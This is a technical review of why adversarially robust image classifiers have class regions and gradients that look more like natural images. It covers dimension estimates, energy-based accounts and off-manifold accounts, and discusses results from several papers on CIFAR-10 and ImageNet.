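Samples that vary equally in k directions, and not at all in the others, have a participation ratio of k. Natural images have a low ratio because most of their variation comes from a few smooth patterns, such as overall brightness.

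The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In d-dimensional data, the fraction of samples for which r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ is μ^(−d), so the observed ratios give an estimate of d. The estimate is far too low in high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so the researchers treat it as a lower bound.

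| Classifier | Pixel values | Participation ratio of samples | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

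The nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension showed the same contrast. They were at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 150 for the most robust ones, and between 20 and 24 for natural images. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put in it.

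Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, those that were more accurate under attack had lower-dimensional samples. The same trend held on ImageNet, where the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8 and used nine classes.

Recognisable pictures appeared only for classes with low-dimensional samples. The paper shows one sample per class for four networks, and more in an appendix. Samples from the ordinary network were noise, as were those from a network with 43% accuracy under attack, whose participation ratios (a measure of dimension) ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network with 60% accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse, at ratios of about 300. One with 71% accuracy produced a horse (ratio 140), a dog (133) and a deer (80).

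Even the samples of robust networks differed statistically from natural images. In natural images, finer patterns are much weaker than coarse ones, while in white noise, patterns of every size are equally strong. The robust networks' samples fell between the two and had more contrast overall than natural images. The directions in which the samples varied most matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

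CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers defined a region for each text, such as "a photo of a bedroom", as all images whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with that of the text. Samples from these regions looked like noise, and the region for a string of random letters had the same dimension as those for real descriptions. But natural photographs typically score about 0.3 against such vague descriptions, and white noise about 0.25, so the 0.6 threshold excludes most real photographs of the thing described.

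### An ellipsoid model of distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a high-dimensional class region could make a network easy to fool. They treat the region as a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions, and choose its centre and a starting image at random within the cube of possible images.

The squared distance from the image to the centre averages D/6, because each pixel value contributes 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole of this distance remains. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, but the ellipsoid's radius R covers part of the way. The expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is then approximately

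(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

In a space of 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance from a random image to an ellipsoid of only a few dimensions is about 512, the same as to another random image. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, the researchers report a squared distance of about 50.

Their formula doesn't reproduce the second figure. The appendix defines R as the root mean square of the radii, which is 19.3 here, so the formula gives (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11. The derivation treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores how far outside the ellipsoid a random image lies along the short axes. Using the nearest point on the true ellipsoid instead gives about 52, which agrees with the reported value.

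In this model, high dimension alone doesn't make a region close. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 would be at a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)² ≈ 468, nearly as far away as a single point. The ellipsoid in the example is close because it is also huge, with far more volume than the entire cube of possible images.

A real class region always has full dimension in the strict sense. The output of any network, robust or ordinary, changes continuously, so if an image is above the 0.9 threshold, every image close enough to it is too. The estimates therefore describe how widely the samples spread, and robust training may make the region thinner or smaller without lowering its true dimension.

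For real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared distance from each noise image to the point where the search stopped. It averaged about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional samples and fell almost to zero for those with the highest. These are upper bounds, since the search doesn't take the shortest route. When they started from natural images instead, with "truck" as the target, the distances were slightly shorter, but the order of the networks was much the same. This supports the link to adversarial examples, which also start from natural images.

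### How the search affects the samples

The search starts from noise and stops at the first image above the threshold. For an ordinary network, that image is very close to the starting noise, so the sample is still almost entirely noise. Measuring the sample's dimension therefore gives little information about the class region.

The participation ratio of N independent samples of pure noise with D pixel values is about N × D / (N + D). For a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images and about 131,000 for ImageNet images. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for ordinary networks, so their estimates match what one would get from pure noise without running the search.

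The result still shows that, for any chosen class, nearly every noise image is close to an image that an ordinary network assigns to that class. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) had earlier supported this with a different method. The researchers started from a training image of another class and allowed it to change only along d randomly chosen directions. They looked for the smallest d at which a search along those directions could usually bring the target class to 50% probability. Fewer than 72 of the 3,072 directions were enough for every CIFAR-10 class. By the researchers' definition, this gives each class region an effective dimension above 3,000.

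But Fort and colleagues also found that higher dimension went with better performance. Dimension rose with the amount of training data and the width of the network, and networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and other common image damage. Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite trend for resistance to attacks. Both results can be true, because Fort and colleagues used a different measure and did not test resistance to worst-case changes. Together, though, the results make it hard to treat low dimension as a general sign that a network sees images as people do.

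The fixed threshold of 0.9 also excludes many natural images from a robust network's region but few from an ordinary network's. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to natural test images that they label correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. The search on a robust network therefore has to run longer to reach the threshold, which removes more of the starting noise. Part of the relationship between robustness, distance and dimension may simply reflect how far the search had to go.

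The relationship between dimension and recognisability is also partly circular, because both measurements come from the same samples. Images of real objects are mostly smooth, which gives them a low participation ratio, while noise has a high one. A set of recognisable horse images could hardly have a ratio of 3,000. The horse and dog images do show that the gradients of the most robust networks contain information about the class, since a search starting from noise could not have found such images otherwise.

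Santurkar and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures much more easily, using networks trained with an older method. They started from smooth seeds that already resembled the class and ran the search for 60 steps regardless of the classifier's confidence. Both choices favour natural-looking results, while starting from noise and stopping early favours noisy ones. Running both searches on the same networks would show how much of the difference comes from the search procedure.

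These studies support only part of the claim that opens the overlap argument. They show that robust classifiers' class regions contain recognisable pictures and that gradients can lead to them, but not that such pictures make up most of the region. Many samples from fairly robust networks look like noise, so a victim distribution based on such a network may spread over many images that show nothing recognisable.

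### Recognisable images from an ordinary network

A suitable search can also find recognisable pictures in an ordinary network. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, generated images with CLIP models that had no adversarial training. Instead of changing each pixel separately, they built the image from layers at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ))

The search builds an image from layers Pᵣ, each r × r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. It enlarges all layers to full size, adds them and uses the tanh function to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. It adjusts every layer at once to bring the image's embedding closer to a text's embedding. Changing a coarse layer alters a large area, so large shapes and colours can emerge instead of fine grain.

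At each of 100 steps, the researchers also averaged the gradient over 32 copies of the image, each with a random shift and added noise. Changing pixels directly without these measures produced typical adversarial noise. Using the random copies and combining three CLIP models gave the image some structure. Adding the layers as well produced coherent scenes, such as an erupting volcano or Cambridge on a winter night. In an example image, the strength of fine patterns also fell off as it does in natural photographs.

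Fort and Whitaker conclude that the images matching a given embedding include both natural-looking pictures and noise, and that which kind is found depends on the search. All three of their models have the same design as the CLIP encoder from which Salvatore and colleagues drew only noise. The comparison isn't exact, because Fort and Whitaker don't report whether their pictures reach a similarity of 0.6. They also show selected examples without measuring quality, and they could not identify why some CLIP models worked badly.

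Their averaging over noisy copies resembles the randomized smoothing that Kaur and colleagues used, so the search may partly have made the network behave like a robust one. Even so, where a class region extends is a separate question from which of its images an attack reaches. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same layered search because unrestricted pixel changes can produce patterns that depend on quirks of one model and have little effect on others.

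An attack on an ordinary network normally searches only for a small change that alters the classification, and a little fine-grained noise is usually enough. The class region also contains more natural-looking images, but the attack will not favour them unless it includes a component that guides the search towards them, such as a generative model.

### Robust classifiers as guides for diffusion models

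Combining a classifier with a generative model gives a more practical test of its gradients. A classifier can guide a diffusion model toward class y by adding its own gradient at each denoising step:

∇ log p(x) + s · ∇ log p(y | x)

The number s sets the strength of the guidance. In guidance, the generative model and the classifier favour the same class. The adversarial distribution has the same structure, but its generative model favours the original image while its classifier favours another class.

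In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) replaced the usual guiding classifier with a robust one. Because this classifier has to work on partly noisy images, they trained it on such images, attacking them with up to seven PGD steps and stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake. They generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels with each type of classifier. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall among real ones in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall among generated ones.

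| Guidance | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement came from using a guide at all, and making it robust added little. The table compares the two guides at different strengths, because the ordinary one worked best at s = 0.5 and the robust one at s = 1. At s = 1, the robust guide had slightly better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). The choice of guide hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, where the best Fréchet distances were 7.58 and 7.62 with guidance and 7.67 without it.

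A guide could improve the Fréchet distance by fooling the network that computes it, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed the same class and came from the same random start. People preferred the robust guide's picture in 40.4% of 5,018 answers and the ordinary guide's in 32.4%, and had no preference in the rest. They were judging which picture was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", so the answers don't separate realism from a better match to the class.

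The ordinary guide probably did well for two reasons. The diffusion model was already conditioned on the class and kept the image close to natural ones, which left less room for adversarial noise. The guide had also been trained on noisy images, which can by itself make gradients more interpretable.

Kawar and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust the gradients of ordinary classifiers, but it doesn't apply to guidance. They correctly note that adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the loss or the labels, so ordinary training cannot rule out such changes. However, the softmax cancels anything added equally to all logits, so the gradient of log p(y | x), which guidance uses, stays the same.

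*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust classifier to correct errors during generation instead of to choose a class. The study uses flow models, which gradually move noise toward an image along a learned path. The researchers ran a trained model backward from real images to find intermediate images that lead to realistic results. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these from the intermediate images that occur in normal generation, and used its gradient to push new images toward the ones found by running the model backward.

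On CIFAR-10, five such corrections reduced the Fréchet distance from 4.34 to 3.47. Much of the benefit was speed, since the uncorrected model reached 3.58 with a more precise solver that used about 134 network evaluations instead of 50. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable, and additional corrections did not consistently help. Bojan and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the score of the better path directly. It reached 3.37, slightly better than the robust classifier, and needed half as many evaluations for each correction.

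## Why robust training turns gradients toward realistic images

Following a robust classifier's gradient often produces recognisable pictures, while following an ordinary classifier's gradient usually produces noise. Both classifiers learn from the same photographs and labels, and neither training loss rewards realistic gradients. There are two main explanations for the difference. In the first, the classifier's outputs are interpreted as energies, and adversarial training lowers and smooths the energy around real images. In the second, robust training makes the classifier less sensitive to changes that lead off the image manifold, so its gradients point along the manifold.

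### A classifier's logits as energies

Let f_y(x) be the logit that a network gives class y for image x. Two energies follow from the logits:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f_k(x))

E(x, y) is low when the network gives class y a high logit, and E(x) is low when at least one class has a high logit. Treating exp(−E(x, y)) as proportional to p(x, y), and exp(−E(x)) as proportional to p(x), turns the classifier into a model of images as well as labels. Dividing the first by the second gives the usual softmax probability p(y | x). As Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, point out, the cross-entropy loss is then a difference between two energies:

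−log p(y | x) = −f_y(x) + log Σₖ exp(f_k(x)) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Suppose a network gives a cat picture logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. Then E(x, cat) is −5 and E(x) is −5.055, so the loss is 0.055, which corresponds to a cat probability of 94.6%.

Joint energy models (JEMs) use this reading in training. A JEM learns to classify and also to give low E(x) to real images and high E(x) to images it generates by Langevin sampling. The original JEM took about 20 sampling steps per weight update, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026).

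### What adversarial training does to the energy

Zhu and colleagues describe adversarial training as a repeated change to the energy:

1. The attack alters a real image to raise the loss, and in doing so raises E(x, y), the energy for the correct class.
2. The weight update lowers the loss on the altered image, and E(x, y) falls there.
3. After many rounds, small changes to a training image can no longer raise its energy by much, so the energy around it is low and nearly flat.

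They measured the first two steps over 50 passes through CIFAR-10. The attack raised E(x, y) throughout training, and the weight updates lowered it. E(x) showed no such pattern; the updates sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

They also mapped E(x, y) around one CIFAR-10 photograph along two random directions. In an ordinary classifier, the energy was high at the photograph and changed sharply around it, and the lowest region was off to one side. A search for low energy would therefore lead away from the real image. In an adversarially trained classifier, the energy was lower at the photograph and changed more smoothly around it. This is only an illustration, because it covers one photograph and two directions in a 3,072-dimensional space.

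Training a JEM also shapes the energy around real images, but in the opposite way. Its sampler searches for low-energy images, and training then raises their energy. Adversarial training has no step that raises the energy of images unlike the training data. It teaches the network to distinguish horses from trucks, but not from noise. This may be why some fairly robust networks still classify noise with high confidence, as Salvatore and colleagues found.

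The loss also leaves the energies undetermined, since adding the same amount to every logit shifts both energies but not the loss. Bojan and colleagues argue that robust classifiers resist such shifts because the attack used in training depends on the gradients. But the usual attack follows the gradient of the loss, which the shift doesn't change, so adversarial training leaves the energies just as undetermined as ordinary training does. If it does produce low energy around real images, part of the reason must be the network's architecture or the way training adjusts the weights.

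### Tests with noise and a modified training method

If flattening the energy is what matters, random noise should act like adversarial changes, but more weakly, because a random change rarely raises the energy much. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on images with three levels of Gaussian noise. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on clean images, but the one trained at a noise level of 8 out of 255 generated pictures that were hard to recognise. At 16, the shape of a ship was visible. At 24, cars, birds and ships were recognisable, though the pictures were still of poor quality.

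The researchers then designed a training method, JEAT, to act on E(x, y) more directly. Its attack raises only E(x, y) instead of the whole loss, and its training includes the JEM term for generated images. JEAT generates images by following the gradient of E(x, y) alone. On CIFAR-10, its images had an Inception Score of 8.80 and a Fréchet distance of 38.24, compared with 7.50 and 60.90 for an ordinary robust classifier.

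Most of this improvement probably comes from the JEM term. A JEM without adversarial training had an Inception Score of 8.66 and a Fréchet distance of 38.40, almost the same as JEAT's. Adversarial training mainly added robustness. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8, JEAT was 30.55% accurate, compared with 6.11% for the JEM. JEAT was less accurate on clean images, at 85.16% compared with 92.90%.

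Zhu and colleagues also tested how well the energy gradients match the score of real images, using a formula that doesn't require the true score. The result, where lower is better, fell from 6.97 for an ordinary classifier to 2.83 with adversarial training, 0.330 for the JEM and 0.023 for JEAT. But a completely flat energy, which contains no information about images, would get zero, and a perfect match would normally get a negative value. The figures are therefore good evidence that the energy became flatter, but not that its gradients match those of natural images more closely.

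### Adversarial examples in place of generated images

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, of adversarial training, connect it more formally to fitting a density. To make real images and their labels more probable, a JEM adjusts its weights in the direction

E_real[∇f_y(x)] − E_model[∇f_ŷ(x̂)]

∇ is now the gradient with respect to the weights, (x, y) is a real image with its label, and (x̂, ŷ) is a pair drawn from the model. The first term raises the logits of real pairs, and the second lowers those of the model's own pairs. Adding and subtracting ∇f_y(x̂) splits the direction into two parts:

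[∇f_y(x) − ∇f_y(x̂)] + [∇f_y(x̂) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂)]

The second bracket, averaged over ŷ, is the gradient of log p(y | x̂). Adversarial training follows this gradient with an adversarial example as x̂. Ordinary training uses a real image as x̂, so it never corrects cases where the model wrongly assigns an image a high probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is why ordinary classifiers generate poor images, and call adversarial training a biased form of density fitting.

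The bias is considerable. In a JEM, x̂ is independent of the real pair, so y is effectively a random label for it, and the second bracket trains the network to make uncertain predictions for x̂. In adversarial training, x̂ is a slightly altered copy of x and y is its correct label, so the same bracket trains the network to make confident predictions. The first bracket lowers the logit of x̂ and so raises its energy, but standard adversarial training omits it. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a term that pulls the predictions for x and x̂ together, whereas the first bracket pushes their logits apart.

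The analysis led to slightly better ways of generating images. Santurkar and colleagues had followed the gradient of the class probability, which lowers E(x, y) but also raises E(x), making the picture less probable overall. Wang and colleagues used the same robust ResNet-50 to compare this method with two others. Lowering E(x, y) alone improved the Inception Score from 9.26 to 9.77 and the Fréchet distance from 56.72 to 56.26. Lowering both energies gave 9.80 and 55.91.

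The details of sampling affected the Inception Score more than the choice of energy did. Santurkar and colleagues had reported a score of 7.5 for this network, and the rerun of their method scored 9.26. That gap of 1.76 is larger than JEAT's gain of 1.30, so Inception Scores from different papers are weak evidence of which training method works better.

Wang and colleagues also tested networks trained adversarially without class labels, which learned to match two altered versions of the same picture. Images generated with one such ResNet-50 had a Fréchet distance (lower is better) of 137.68 with a PGD-based method and 40.25 with a method that also encouraged variety across the batch. Networks can therefore generate images without being trained on class labels, but a poor result may come from the sampling method rather than the network.

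### Energy gaps, robustness and generation

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much an attack changes the energy of CIFAR-10 images in models trained in several ways. SADAJEM is a later, more stable version of JEM, and EB-JDAT is the paper's own method.

| Training | Average energy gap between clean and attacked images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
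| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 68.76% |

Classifiers with a smaller gap are more robust. This is almost true by definition, because the loss is a difference of energies and a robust classifier is one whose loss changes little under attack. The table therefore describes robustness in terms of energy but doesn't explain it.

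Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training brings the energies of attacked images close to those of clean images, while joint energy-based models (JEMs) bring the energies of generated images close to those of clean ones. Resistance to attack and the ability to generate images therefore seem to depend on different parts of the energy. EB-JDAT is meant to align clean, attacked and generated images by adding two terms to adversarial training, one that reduces the energy difference between clean and attacked images and the JEM term for generated images.

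The best version of EB-JDAT was 90.39% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 66.30% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its generated images had a Fréchet distance of 27.42 and an Inception Score of 8.05. The original JEM had a Fréchet distance of 38.40 and was 4.28% accurate under AutoAttack. The strongest JEM in the comparison generated better images than EB-JDAT, with a Fréchet distance of 17.38, but was only 29.63% accurate under attack.

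To find out what each term contributes, the researchers added them one at a time to a second version of the method:

| Terms used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Also the energy gap between clean and attacked images | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| Also generated images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

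Adversarial training alone (the first row) already provides nearly all the robustness. It also exceeds the 50% to 56% that other adversarial training methods reached with the same architecture, so the energy terms can't explain most of EB-JDAT's advantage over those methods.

The classifier in the same row had 63% accuracy under attack but produced very poor images, which is evidence against any simple link between robustness and generation. The failure may be exaggerated, because training collapsed after 41 passes through the data, while the other two versions completed all 100, and because the starting images may have been unsuitable. In the same paper, an energy-based version of TRADES had a Fréchet distance of 30.74 with one kind of starting image and 177.92 with another.

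### Training robust classifiers to generate

Other researchers have adapted adversarial training to generate images. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) trains a separate network for each CIFAR-10 class to distinguish that class's images from adversarially altered images of the other classes. The attack alters an image from another class to raise the network's output, and training lowers the output for the altered image. The network thus learns to reject images that only appear to belong to its class, which ordinary adversarial training does not teach.

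Yin compared the ten networks with an ordinary robust classifier by generating images from each with the same search. After seven steps, the Fréchet distance was 50.38 for the ten networks and 61.84 for the robust classifier. When the search started from real images, the distances were 37.92 and 43.65. After ten steps, all four distances were 4 to 7 points worse. Pushing an image further toward the target class can therefore make it less realistic, even with a network trained to model that class.

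*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two kinds of training in one network. The researchers first trained a robust classifier in the usual way. In a second stage, they also took unrelated photographs, used PGD to lower their E(x), and trained the network to tell the altered photographs from real images. The largest version generated 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet pictures. Its results matched those of VAR-d16, which generates a picture in sequence, and surpassed those of two strong diffusion models.

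With this method, the network learns only the support of the data distribution, which is the set of images with nonzero density, and not how common each image is. Yin and colleagues show that the ideal solution gives every real image an E(x) of exactly zero, whether it is typical or rare. Yin, Li and Rohde had reached the same conclusion for a simpler version of the method in *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*. Learning only the support may help image quality, since the most probable images under a density model tend to be blurred or blank.

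Training a network both to classify images and to model them can match human vision better than putting nearly all the weight on either task. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained sets of JEMs with the same architecture and data but varied how much weight the training objective gave to each task. On six comparisons with human vision, the best match was always at an intermediate weighting, often near an equal mix. One comparison tested whether the networks relied on the same image regions that people had marked as helpful for recognising an object. None of these networks had adversarial training, so the study separates the effect of generative training from that of robustness.

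### Sensitivity on and off the manifold

The second explanation concerns the direction of the gradient at a natural image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) splits a small change u to a natural image x into a part along the image manifold, u_on, and a part perpendicular to it, u_off. The network's output for one class is f(x).

A classifier has relative off-manifold robustness if the perpendicular part of random noise accounts for little of the change in its output:

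E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

It has on-manifold gradient alignment if little of its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold:

‖∇f(x) − ∇_on f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

∇_on f(x) is the part of the gradient along the manifold, and ρ₂ is zero when the whole gradient lies along it. A gradient in a random direction would have a high ρ₂, because nearly all of it would be perpendicular to the manifold.

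Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two properties are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, as the noise shrinks to zero. Very small noise u changes the output by approximately ∇f(x) · u. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f(x)‖², and the perpendicular noise contributes σ² times the squared length of the gradient's perpendicular component. The σ² cancels in the ratio, leaving the second definition. For larger noise, the equivalence requires assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves.

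### An example in two dimensions

Suppose every image is a point (x₁, x₂), and natural images all lie on the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0. The sign of x₁ determines an image's class. A linear classifier computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses the class by the sign of f. The gradient of f is (w₁, w₂) everywhere, so the share of its squared length perpendicular to the axis is w₂² / (w₁² + w₂²).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Perpendicular share | Smallest change that brings the image (1, 0) to the boundary | Length of the change |
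|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 90% | (−0.10, −0.30) | 0.32 |
| (1, 0.2) | 4% | (−0.96, −0.19) | 0.98 |

Both classifiers label every natural image correctly. An attacker can fool the first with a short step that leads mostly off the axis. This step hardly changes x₁, so it only adds something like grain to the image. To fool the second, the attacker must move the image almost all the way along the axis to the other class, which changes what the image shows.

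Ordinary training does not favor the second classifier. Since x₂ is zero in all the training images, w₂ has no effect on the loss and stays at its random starting value. Adding a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, λ(w₁² + w₂²), drives w₂ to zero because reducing it does not increase the classification loss, while w₁ stays large because classification depends on it. If λ is too large, w₁ shrinks as well, and the classifier stops responding to the difference between the classes.

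Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training works similarly for neural networks. The training treats all directions alike, but only sensitivity along the manifold helps to classify the training images. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for neural networks. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which builds an image-editing method on this account, states that off-manifold robustness forces gradients to lie approximately along the manifold. The theorem supports that statement for small changes, but it doesn't show that robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

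### Signal and distractor

A gradient that lies along the manifold may still be unrelated to the class. For example, changing the sky behind a bird gives another natural image but shouldn't affect whether a classifier recognises the bird. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels that carries all the information about the label, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the label. In this example, the bird could be the signal and the background the distractor.

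They prove that the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one given full knowledge of the data distribution, lie on the signal manifold. Responding to the distractor would not improve such a classifier's predictions. Natural images have no density off the manifold, which would normally leave the classifier's behaviour there undefined, so the proof uses a slightly noisy version of the data distribution. They also propose, without proof, that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

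To test the distinction, they added the letter "A" to MNIST pictures as a distractor. They then put noise on either the digit or the letter and measured how much the classifier's output changed. An ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much greater for an adversarially trained one.

The division into signal and distractor doesn't suit every task. An original MNIST image has no distractor, since the whole digit matters and the background is blank. In datasets with many classes, the background often gives information about the label, so it belongs to the signal. A classifier that associates horses with blue sky might then have gradients on the signal manifold, but following them would change the sky rather than the horse.

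### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues measured sensitivity to changes on and off the manifold in CIFAR-10 classifiers with varying degrees of robust training. They used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold around each image, added random noise along or perpendicular to it, and recorded how much the class probabilities changed. They repeated the experiment with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training.

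To judge the gradients, they compared them with the class score from a diffusion model. At noise level σ, this score is (D(x, σ) − x) / σ², where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of the image. The researchers used LPIPS to measure how similar the gradient and the score look as images. All the training methods showed the same three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradients to diffusion scores |
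|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than along it | Roughly constant | High | Low, but rising with robustness |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than along it | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Falling |

Moderate robust training removes sensitivity to changes off the manifold and barely affects other sensitivity. Stronger training also removes sensitivity to changes between natural images. The classifier needs this sensitivity, so its accuracy drops, and its gradients become less like the diffusion scores. The same decline occurred on 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet images. On full-size ImageNet, the researchers tested only publicly available robust networks, and similarity to the diffusion scores rose with robustness throughout.

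The diffusion score is an imperfect standard for a classifier's gradient because it approximates the gradient of log p(x | y), the direction that makes an image more probable among images of class y. A classifier's gradient should match the gradient of log p(y | x), which leaves out whatever would make the image more probable regardless of class. LPIPS was designed for photographs, so its ratings of gradients are harder to interpret. Part of the similarity might arise because both the scores and the robust gradients are smoother than an ordinary classifier's gradients, but smoothness alone would not easily explain why similarity falls again under excessive robustness.

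### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse relationship by training classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images. They added a term to the loss:

cross-entropy + λ · Σₜ [1 − cos(∇f_t(x), g(x, t))]

∇f_t(x) is the gradient of the logit for class t with respect to the image, and g(x, t) is a target direction that should make the image look more like class t. The cosine term compares only their directions, so it doesn't reward small gradients, which could increase robustness on their own.

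The researchers tried four kinds of target. The first three point from x toward a single picture: an arbitrary training image of class t, the average of all its images, or the nearest of a limited set of them. The fourth comes from a diffusion model and uses Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(t | x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

This difference removes the part that would make an image more probable regardless of its class. The diffusion model estimates both scores at a moderate noise level. With too little noise, the scores are almost identical, and with too much, their difference depends little on the image.

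The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18. AutoAttack used a budget of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

| Training | Clean images | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest neighbours | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to diffusion scores | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
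| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every target made the classifier much more robust than ordinary training did, but considerably lowered its clean accuracy. Raising λ made the gradients look more aligned and increased robustness further. On STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 for training, alignment to diffusion scores gave 65.96% accuracy under the L2 attack, compared with 46.04% for L2 adversarial training. Adding the method to TRADES, a form of adversarial training, also raised accuracy from 43.54% to 45.78% under L∞ attacks and from 57.41% to 62.66% under L2 attacks.

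The results for single images suggest another explanation. Moving a photograph toward one arbitrary picture of a horse only blends the two pictures and does little to make the photograph more horse-like. Yet training on such directions brought accuracy under the L2 attack to nearly 47%. These directions are exactly the gradients of −½‖x − r_t‖², where r_t is the chosen picture of class t, so the network is learning the gradients of a simple classifier that picks the class whose chosen picture is closest. Such a classifier responds to large-scale differences between pictures and only slightly to faint grain. Much of the robustness may come from this smooth behaviour rather than from realistic gradients, although the more principled diffusion targets worked better.

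*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found a similar effect with an even simpler target. Training class gradients to match the edges in an image gave 60% of the robustness of the best adversarial training. Doing the same with loss gradients did not work well. An edge map shows where objects are but not how to change them into another class, so gradients can improve robustness without showing how to make a realistic image of the target class.

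### Where the explanations agree and differ

Both explanations predict that ordinary classifiers have noisy gradients and that several kinds of robust training can improve them, so experiments with noise-trained and smoothed classifiers can't distinguish them. Adding noise flattens the energy around real images. It also reduces sensitivity mainly in directions that lead off the manifold, because most directions in pixel space do.

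The two accounts differ more clearly on excessive robustness. Zhu and colleagues attribute the ability to generate images to a low and flat energy, which suggests that flatter is better. But a completely flat energy would have no gradient to follow. According to the off-manifold account, flatness helps only in directions that lead away from natural images, and the energy must still change along the manifold. Gradient quality declines under excessive robustness, which supports the off-manifold account.

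The energy account covers more of the search that generates an image than the equivalence theorem does. The theorem applies to gradients at natural images, but the search usually starts from noise or a blurred seed, and good gradients at natural images don't guarantee that a search starting elsewhere will reach one. This might explain how the classifier in the first row of the EB-JDAT experiment could be robust but generate poor images, though nobody measured its gradients at natural images.

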